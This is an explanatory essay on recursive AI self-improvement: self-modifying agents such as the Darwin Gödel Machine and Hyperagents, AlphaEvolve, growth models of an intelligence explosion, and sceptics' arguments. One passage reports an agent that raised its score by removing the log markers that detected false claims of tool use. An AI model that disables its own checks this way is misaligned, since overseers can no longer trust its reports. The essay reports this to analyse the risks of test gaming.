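After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents found improvements that a human programmer might have made, such as viewing part of a file at a time, or making several attempts and asking a model to choose the best.

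When the researchers had the original agent do all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents. Progress was also worse when each agent replaced the last, with no archive kept. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them.

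The new code also improved results with a different model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

The system didn't change the language model, the test problems, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. The starting agent was also deliberately basic, so part of the gain came from catching up with what human engineers already knew. The best agent roughly matched the best open-source design that the benchmark's organisers had checked, but fell short of the best closed ones.

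### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses a similar loop to improve other programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, code that scores any candidate (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Gemini models then propose changes, the evaluator scores the resulting programs, and the system stores them for use in later proposals.

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and also works for complex numbers, where it was the first improvement in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems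 in mathematics, and it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The approach doesn't depend on Google's own models, since *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve also sped up a frequently used piece of code in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the training time by 1%. That suggests the code had accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. Google Cloud adds that AlphaEvolve found a better way of scheduling jobs in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

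This is a feedback loop, because Gemini helped speed up its own training. But it works much like Yampolskiy's compiler, because finishing training 1% sooner doesn't make the model any better at finding the next speed-up. Google could spend the savings on more research, although 1% would fund little. A better model would help more, since AlphaEvolve got better results when it used better models.

### What testing costs

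AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a computer can score the answers, which excludes anything that needs experiments by hand. The system may spend around 100 hours of computing time scoring a single candidate. People also have to decide what to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users of AlphaEvolve put in "significant effort over many months" to find constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

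One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, even though each new agent needed only a few changes to its Python code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues would like future versions to train new language models too, but they left this out because of the computing it would require. If testing each candidate took a month of training, testing 80 in sequence would take more than six years. Candidates could be tested on small models first, but the system would need some basis for applying the results to large ones.

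Test scores can also overstate how good an agent is. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 problems that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The original agent had scored about 14% on both, so the 50 problems were probably not much easier than the full set. Most likely, the system picked an agent that scored well partly through luck and partly because it suited those 50 problems.

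A worse failure is a change that raises the score but defeats the score's purpose. In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers tried to use it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tools. They detected false claims using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent raised its score by removing the markers, which disabled the detector without fixing the problem. The agent did not need great intelligence to do something close to the wireheading that Yampolskiy described.

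Developers can make it harder for a system to game a test by hiding the test from it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a system called AIDE² that keeps a rewrite of itself only after an evaluation it cannot see. Hiding the test helps when a system has memorised the answers, but it helps less when the test measures the wrong thing. The abilities that matter most for AI research, such as choosing a promising question, are among the hardest to score.

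### Successors that rewrite the improvement procedure

Later systems made the search more efficient. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do, because an agent with a mediocre score may still produce good descendants. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares its attempts at several tasks, or compares itself with an agent from another branch of the family tree, instead of learning from one failure at a time. Published scores for such systems reach 78.3% on a sample of 60 SWE-bench problems. The scores come from different language models and different samples, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to better self-improvement.

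Liu and van der Schaar (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Position*, that the improvement procedures themselves were rigid and generalised poorly. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, used a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. It also relied on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task gets better at rewriting itself. This is reasonable when the task is programming, but an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at editing its own code.

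In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure part of the code that an agent can rewrite. Their agents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine at programming and also improved at two other tasks. One was predicting whether conferences had accepted AI papers. Accuracy on new papers rose from zero to 71%, though the first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The other task was writing the reward functions that train a simulated robot, where the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward function.

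The agents had also added tools for improving themselves, some of which recorded how each version had performed, what had gone wrong and what to try next. To test whether these tools were useful elsewhere, the researchers moved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvement procedure and allowed 50 rounds of changes. The typical gain was zero with the original procedure, while a procedure evolved on the other tasks raised accuracy by 63 percentage points. Transferring the evolved procedure without the evolved problem-solver gave almost the same result.

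This is the clearest case so far of a program that improved its own ability to improve itself. Eleven years earlier, Yampolskiy had called such programs purely theoretical.

### Whether the gains compound

In the next experiment, the researchers let agents keep improving their own procedures for 200 rounds on the grading task. Those that began with the evolved procedure reached 64% accuracy and those that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience from earlier tasks had given the first group a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised their final accuracy. With only five runs of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

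Progress in these experiments probably levels off in large part because the language model is frozen. An agent can give the same model better tools, clearer instructions and more attempts, but these bring limited gains if the model cannot produce the right idea. Fixed benchmarks also limit measured progress, because no score can exceed 100% and the last few problems are usually the hardest. The levelling-off is therefore weak evidence that self-improvement must fade in general. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving in a longer run.

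These systems show that a program can design a better version of itself without solving the problems that Löb and Rice raised. The models in the 2025 experiments were far weaker than those of late 2026, so a lack of programming skill no longer seems to be the obstacle. Showing that the gains compound would require an experiment in which later generations improve faster than earlier ones with the same computing power and human help. The experiment would also have to let the agents train new models, as AI companies have begun to let their own systems do.

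## When self-improvement accelerates and when it slows

A better AI system speeds up the search for the next improvement, but that improvement may also be harder to find. Whether the gains compound depends on which effect is stronger. A few equations are enough to work out when each effect is stronger, using dA/dt for the rate at which a quantity A changes.

### One equation for growth

Let A measure how good AI systems are at AI research. The simplest model of the feedback loop makes the speed of progress depend on A alone:

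$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{s}$$

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent s measures how strong the feedback is. If s is 0, better AI doesn't help with research and A rises by the same amount every year. If s is 1, a system that is twice as good makes progress twice as fast.

Strictly speaking, progress accelerates when the growth rate, which is yearly progress as a fraction of the current level, rises. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of kA^(s−1). When s is 1, the growth rate is k, so growth is exponential. When s is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A may still grow without limit, but more slowly than an exponential. With s = ½, for example, it eventually grows as the square of time. When s is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth.

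Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(s−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−s) times as long. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year:

| s | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 years | 0.25 years | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |

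With s = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so any number of doublings takes less than 1/(1 − 0.7071), or about 3.4 years, in total. With s = 0.5, the tenth doubling alone takes about 23 years.

In Chalmers's "speed explosion", each doubling takes half as long as the last, which corresponds to s = 2. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had described the same process in 1985. In his version, AI systems take over the research behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing speed.

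Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of research. Ord notes that keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more labour and money. A more realistic equation has to include that increase.

### Jones's equation with AI researchers

The economist Charles Jones published such an equation in 1995, in a model of how research produces new technology:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

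Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that measures how productive researchers are. The other two symbols represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work and the difficulty of coordinating a large group, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which they call "fishing out".

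Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers, L, stays the same, the growth rate falls as technology advances. To keep it steady, L must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for instance, a field that relies on people must hire enough of them to quadruple its researchers each time A doubles.

AI research could instead supply its own labour. Let A now mean the amount of research labour that AI systems provide per unit of compute, and let C be the compute they run on. Then L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

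$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If C is fixed, this is the first equation again with s = 1 + λ − β. So s is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the research returns, λ/β, are above 1. Each time A doubles, keeping up the pace takes 2^(β/λ) times as much labour. The doubling itself provides twice as much, which is more than enough when λ is greater than β.

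Some authors use the letter r for s, as Ord does, and others use it for λ/β, the returns to research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the second meaning, defining r so that if inputs grow at g% a year, outputs grow at r × g%. λ/β exceeds 1 exactly when s does, but the two otherwise differ. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, research returns are 1.5 and s is 1.1. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, research returns are still 1.5 but s is 1.3. If the first doubling takes a year, the model reaches infinity after about 15 years in the first case and about 5 in the second. Growth therefore accelerates when λ/β is above 1, and it accelerates more sharply the larger λ − β is.

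Forethought illustrates returns above 1 with human population. More people could produce more ideas for better farming, which fed still more people. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. But a loop can follow this accelerating pattern for a very long time and then stop. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, mainly because people have had fewer children, which the simple feedback model leaves out.

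Substituting CA for L assumes that AI systems do all the research and that a better system counts only as more labour of the same kind. Both are large simplifications. Ord therefore describes the result as a labour explosion, not strictly an intelligence explosion. He suggests treating it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. That seems right if the efficiency gains are real, but the bound could still be too high if λ/β is overestimated.

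### Adding up several loops

AI progress has more than one feedback loop, and some have several stages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities of a loop's stages gives a value for that loop, and progress accelerates if the values for all the loops add up to more than 1.

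Their basic model of AI has two loops. In the direct loop, past gains in algorithmic efficiency make new gains easier or harder to find. In the indirect loop, greater efficiency produces more capable AI, which then finds further efficiency gains. Suppose that the direct loop contributes 0.2, that 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 1.2%. The total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, which is below 1, so growth slows. If 1% more capability sped up discovery by 1.8% instead, the total would be 1.1, which is above 1, and growth would accelerate. In the model with L = CA, the direct loop contributes 1 − β, the indirect loop contributes λ, and their sum is s.

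Good was wrong to think that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, because the total could be below 1 even if AI did all the research. (Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity in finite time, but their objection applies equally to the weaker meaning.) The rule also doesn't require AI to do all the research, as long as its help makes the total large enough.

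Elasticities can also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback may well weaken, so acceleration at one time need not last. Even a temporary acceleration could be enormous. Suppose that s is 1.5 for the first ten doublings in the table and then drops to 0.5. A grows about a thousandfold in the first 3.3 years. The eleventh doubling takes 16 days, like the tenth. Each later doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, so the second ten doublings also take 3.3 years. After 6.6 years A has grown about a millionfold, although the loop was below the threshold for half of that time.

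### Growth that accelerates without reaching infinity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^s, any s above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. His main counterexample is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

The growth rate here is log A, which rises as A does, so A grows faster than exponentially. But log A grows only exponentially, so A remains finite at every date. Because log A doubles at regular intervals, A takes as long to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million.

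The doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings could never happen in a finite time. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, since if the first doubling took a year, a million doublings would take about 14 years.

The same reasoning gives a test for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A). A small increase dA takes dA/f(A) of time, so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

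$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If A grows at a rate f(A) that stays positive, it becomes infinite in finite time when the integral of 1/f(A), from A's starting value to infinity, is finite. The integral is infinite for f(A) = A log A but finite for f(A) = A(log A)².

Ord thinks A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. He accepts that this is a narrow possibility, since a little duplicated work or fishing out (new ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones are used up) would prevent it. If progress were really continuous, as these equations assume, the difference between exponential and singular growth would be mostly a curiosity.

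### How long each step takes

AI progress comes in discrete steps, because a developer has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help produce the next one. The time this takes, which Ord calls the generation time, matters a great deal.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of dA/dt = A², with time in years. It reaches infinity after exactly one year. If improvements instead arrive only once a year, each adding A² to the current level, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. It remains finite after any number of years because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

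Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, which is possible only if the steps keep getting shorter. If $T_n$ is the duration of the nth turn of the loop and $\Delta A_n$ is the gain it produces, Ord's theorem is

$$A \text{ has a singularity} \iff \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Both conditions are necessary. If the durations don't have a finite sum, only finitely many turns fit before any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, A never passes some fixed level, even after infinitely many turns. When the durations have a finite sum and the gains don't, A passes every level before a fixed date, which is the start date plus the sum of the durations.

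Solomonoff's example meets both, because its generation time halves at every step. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that generation times can shrink much more slowly and still produce a singularity. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the durations are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the sum is infinite and there is no singularity.

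Larger gains per step cannot make up for steps that shorten too slowly. Ord compares two processes. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity in finite time.

But the comparison also shows that whether a process is singular is a poor guide to its speed in practice. If the first process starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth turn gives a 620-digit number. The second process takes about 100 units of time to reach infinity, but after 99% of that time, A has risen by only about 460. A proof that AI progress will not be singular would therefore be no reason to expect slow progress.

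### A minimum generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or AI systems can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making process can take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An agent can redesign its own supporting code in seconds, but this improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Repeated redesigns would probably soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stayed the same. The experiments with self-modifying agents and frozen language models are consistent with this.

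Suppose that every generation doubles A, that the first takes 12 months, and that each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. If generations can be arbitrarily short, the durations add up to 60 months, and A reaches infinity at month 60. If no generation can take less than a month, A has doubled 16 times by then, which is a 65,000-fold increase, and it keeps doubling once a month. This growth is exponential, so its rate no longer rises, but that rate is twelve times what it was at the start.

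Ord considers a path of this kind plausible and divides it into phases:

1. Human researchers drive steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls towards machine speeds. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

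The second phase is a self-sustaining acceleration if the loop alone drives it. It amounts to an intelligence explosion if AI gets far enough before the later phases end the acceleration. The phases depend on the assumption that each turn of the loop improves A by a constant proportion. If each turn instead added a constant amount, growth would be linear once the generation time reached its minimum.

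So the time between improvements is worth measuring separately from their size. Doubling time, the more usual statistic, combines the two, so it can shrink towards zero even when every generation takes a year, because each generation brings a bigger improvement. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

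All of these equations depend on a number A, but there is no agreed numerical scale for intelligence. Chalmers had already noticed that his argument could work on one scale and fail on another, and the growth equations have the same problem.

In chess, for example, Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, it is correct to describe its progress as linear, based on its rating, or as exponential, because its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 each year.

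A change of scale can also reverse a verdict about acceleration. Imagine that a measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Ord describes the continuation of this pattern as roughly

$$A(t) = e^{0.05t^2}$$

with t in months. The growth rate rises steadily, although A never becomes infinite at a finite date. Now measure ability by log A instead. It equals 0.05t², and its growth rate is 2/t, which falls every month. The same AI systems are accelerating on the first scale and slowing on the second.

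Singularities are less sensitive to this problem. If A goes to infinity at some date, so does log A, and Ord shows that the test for singular growth gives the same answer for any two measures that go to infinity together. But one measure can go to infinity while others stay finite. For example, if A is the average number of tasks a system completes between mistakes, A goes to infinity as the system's reliability approaches 100%. This only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Other systems might still solve harder problems or use far less compute.

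Ord has a similar worry about the time horizon, a popular measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them. A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at that kind of task, however long, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new examples.

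Defining A as research labour per unit of compute avoids some of this trouble, because labour has a practical meaning. A doubles when the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. But it is hard to decide how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth.

Measurements from a finite period cannot prove or rule out singular growth, which depends on the whole future path of f(A) or of the generation time. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion. Near the threshold, however, small measurement errors can completely change the prediction.

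### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating all research labour as interchangeable. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The model also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

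Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Both improve with the level of technology A:

$$\text{human-only share of tasks} = A^{-\mu}, \qquad \text{efficiency} = cA^{\eta}$$

where c is a constant. The exponents μ and η measure how quickly each part improves. A third number, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. Tadepalli takes it to be between 0 and 1. At 0, research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and higher values allow more flexibility. Research output then takes the place of L in Jones's equation.

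With compute and human labour fixed, progress accelerates indefinitely if and only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

The efficiency condition resembles the earlier one and becomes λ/β > 1 when η is 1. It is necessary because capability alone does not create more labour. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers. If AI learns to do more of the tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same compute covers more kinds of work, but the company can never get more than the work of 2,000 researchers.

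The capability condition is necessary because people slow the rest of the research if they remain essential to part of it. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses in the main calibration, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks raises total research output at most about sixfold, and on 90% of the tasks at most about 370-fold. The share of tasks that only people can do has to keep shrinking fast enough for this limit to rise. For example, if λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and σ is 0.6, each doubling of A has to eliminate at least 21% of the tasks that still need people. If σ is 0, the minimum is 44%.

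In this model, a small share of research tasks always remains human-only, but acceleration can continue if that share shrinks quickly enough. The loop can therefore take off while human researchers are still needed.

Neither kind of progress can compensate for the other, so the outcome depends on the slower one. Tadepalli's rough calibration suggests that capability is well past its threshold while efficiency is very close to its own. Both meet their thresholds in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion.

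The two-part model still has the original problem within each task, where it treats one excellent answer as equivalent to several adequate ones. This assumption is more plausible for debugging code than for choosing a research direction. The model also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments or for training new models. Because Tadepalli treats progress as continuous, meeting both conditions makes A infinite in finite time. Ord's argument about generation time gives good reason to accept the acceleration without accepting the infinite result.

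### Large speed-ups without an explosion

If research returns are below 1, the loop cannot sustain acceleration by itself, but it can still make AI progress much faster than it was when people did the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a technical note on the Alignment Forum. According to *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a commentary on the note, research returns of 0.7 would give 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, assuming no growth in compute and Greenblatt's median estimates for the other inputs.

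Jones's equation can reproduce this mechanism. In this example, λ = 0.35 and β = 0.5, so λ/β is 0.7, and A has been tripling every year. AI then takes over the research and multiplies the available labour by 100. Because of duplicated work, progress becomes only 100^0.35, or about 5, times as fast. The growth rate then falls because each gain in A adds less labour than the next gain requires.

In the first year, A grows as much as it would have in 3.6 years at the old pace. In the next four years, it makes 2.3, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1 years' worth of progress. Progress slows each year, but the five years still produce almost ten years' worth. I chose these inputs only to show how the mechanism works, so the similarity to Greenblatt's result does not confirm it.

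The size of the initial jump matters most here, and it is easy to overstate. AI systems will probably take over research gradually, and each will use up some of the easier discoveries before the next arrives. Fully automated research might then be a much smaller jump from the systems of a few months earlier than from people working alone. The same total progress could be spread over a longer period.

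If compute keeps growing, a loop below the threshold can also provide a lasting speed-up. Suppose that research returns are 0.5 and that compute doubles every year. If AI labour grew only with compute, A would grow by half a doubling a year. But that half doubling adds labour, which brings another quarter of a doubling, then an eighth, and so on. The total is one doubling a year, twice as much as without the feedback. In general the feedback multiplies the speed by

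$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

where r is the research returns. At 0.9 the multiplier is 10. At 1 the series has no finite sum, which is the threshold for acceleration again.

In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson uses a version of this formula and credits Greenblatt with the underlying point. In this version, r includes only the returns to research labour, because better software does not by itself provide more chips for experiments. The calculator also allows for a change in how fast the research workforce grows, since the number and quality of AI researchers would rise with compute instead of with hiring. Davidson's quick best guess is that automation would make software progress 3.3 times as fast. If software and compute each account for half of AI progress, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

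Both calculations are rough estimates. Greenblatt's describes the first year with fixed compute, while Davidson's describes a steady pace with growing compute. Both show that rejecting an intelligence explosion is not enough to conclude that automating AI research will change little. Ord gives the simplest example. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, every year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, along with many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

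## Diminishing returns and the case for slower growth

Hardly anyone disputes that improvements to AI get harder to find, and Jones's equation includes a term for this difficulty. People who expect growth to slow think the difficulty will rise faster than AI's ability to overcome it.

### The slowdown hypothesis

The cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti named the slowdown hypothesis in a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). They think humanlike AI is possible and find none of the philosophical objections to it really compelling. But they also think the work grows as researchers study intelligence, because a single ability, such as vision, turns out to consist of several, and each becomes its own research field.

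They measure how far a machine is from full intelligence by adding up its shortfalls:

$$D(t)=\sum_{p}\bigl(1-b_p(t)\bigr)$$

Each *p* is a component of intelligence, such as recognising colours in changing light, and $b_p$ is the machine's performance at it, from 0 to 1. Research gradually raises every $b_p$ towards 1, but some components lead to new ones, which the machine initially performs badly. In one example, the number of components grows by 20% every five years, and these additions keep raising D even though the machine never gets worse at anything. In a milder version, later components matter less and appear less often, and D stays around 1 for a century instead of falling to zero.

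D can rise while the machine improves, because it adds up the machine's shortfalls on a growing list of components. A machine that falls 50% short on each of 10 components has a D of 5, and one that falls 20% short on each of 40 components has a D of 8. Plebe and Perconti acknowledge that D depends on which components are known at the time and is not an absolute measure of intelligence.

Their historical evidence is also outdated. They pointed to a small neural network from 1990 that learned some grammar from a vocabulary of a few words, and wrote that no model had matched it in the next twenty years. They also knew of no machine that could design a new algorithm. Since then, general training methods have produced models that handle text, images and code without a separate research programme for every component, and AlphaEvolve has designed new algorithms.

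Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in the same book that if returns diminished steeply, natural selection should have taken much longer to get from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. That step took far less time than the one from the first brains to *Australopithecus*. This is decent evidence against a steep slowdown below the human level, but weaker evidence about what happens above that level or in research, where people may already have used up the easiest ideas.

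### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar argument in a 2011 magazine article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of argument maps, quotes passages in which they write that a deeper understanding of any natural system usually requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They expected this obstacle, which they called the complexity brake, to slow brain science, and thought that nobody could write the software for an intelligence explosion without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

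Allen and Greaves argued against a particular date, 2045, and thought an explosion might still happen eventually. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* objects that they described progress only in qualitative terms. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, that alone doesn't show whether an explosion will happen by a given year.

The brake may well be real in neuroscience, but training let AI developers avoid it. To apply the argument to AI today, someone would have to show that finding better training methods gets more complicated in the same way.

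### Modis and S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis, also writing in *Singularity Hypotheses*, argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. It follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

$$X(t)=\frac{M}{1+e^{-a(t-t_0)}}$$

M is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the midpoint and *a* sets the steepness. The speed of growth is proportional to both the growth so far and the growth still to come. At first, most of the growth is still to come, so the curve looks exponential. When the curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, a difference Modis thinks most people would notice.

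So if a trend still looks exponential, its ceiling is probably at least seven times the present level. But Modis needs a maximum, and he gets one of about ten times the present level by assuming that nothing affects society seriously until it has reached a tenth of its final size. One of his own examples counts against this assumption, since he writes that cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport by the early 1930s, when cumulative US oil production was at about 7% of its eventual ceiling.

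Modis also expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the 2020s. He cited Intel's forthcoming Poulson chip, with 3.1 billion transistors, as a sign of the slowdown. By 2022 the largest processors had 114 billion, about 37 times as many.

He was criticizing the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, who replied that each technology does follow an S-curve, but a new one replaces it when it reaches its limits. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits then replaced individual transistors, while the price of a calculation kept falling. Software can also improve when hardware does not. Kurzweil cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made the solution about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it about 43,000 times faster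 again.

Modis answers that a chain of S-curves is part of a larger S-curve. Physics sets limits, so he is probably right in the very long run. But we can't tell from the curve's shape how high the limit is, and AI could go through an intelligence explosion before reaching it.

### Felten's chess argument

Computer chess gives the sceptics a more exact model. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten noted that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen almost linearly for over thirty years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms had grown exponentially.

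Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. In symbols, with intelligence I:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\propto\log I$$

Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. A machine with a million times some baseline intelligence would make progress only six times as fast as one with ten times that baseline. Felten finds diminishing returns of this kind very plausible but doesn't claim to know that they apply.

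Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes an even weaker outcome, the "intelligence fizzle", though he does not expect it. Suppose *w* units of work improve an AI by log *w*, and the AI adds that gain to the work it puts into improving itself. If *w* is 1,000, the first gain is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting it raises the total gain to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

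Felten's conclusion depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. His equation lets a machine's design ability set the *amount* of intelligence it adds each year. But improvements in AI often work as percentages. For instance, a better training method may cut the compute needed by a fifth, whatever the starting level. If design ability set the percentage growth instead, the equation would be

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\propto I\log I$$

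which is Ord's example of growth that keeps accelerating without reaching infinity. The same logarithm leads to nearly linear growth in one case and faster-than-exponential growth in the other. Percentage gains may also get harder to find, of course, but the chess ratings don't show how quickly that would happen in AI research.

### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the popular neural network tool Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Yudkowsky answered it almost passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

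Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. He concludes that improving the brain alone would achieve little, like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while everything else runs at the old pace. Yudkowsky agrees that every mind needs some experience, but sees no reason it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. Go is unusually favourable because a computer can play millions of games and the winner is always clear. Some AI research offers feedback that quick, but much of it doesn't.

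Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that nearly all of those problems have no pattern, whereas the real world has many. He gives the example of an old rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

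$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about two-thirds. It soon adapts to any bias, so it is more general than always guessing 73%. But when heads and tails strictly alternate, the rule can't detect the pattern and a person would, so the person is more general still. The theorem doesn't prevent a machine from being more general than people in this sense.

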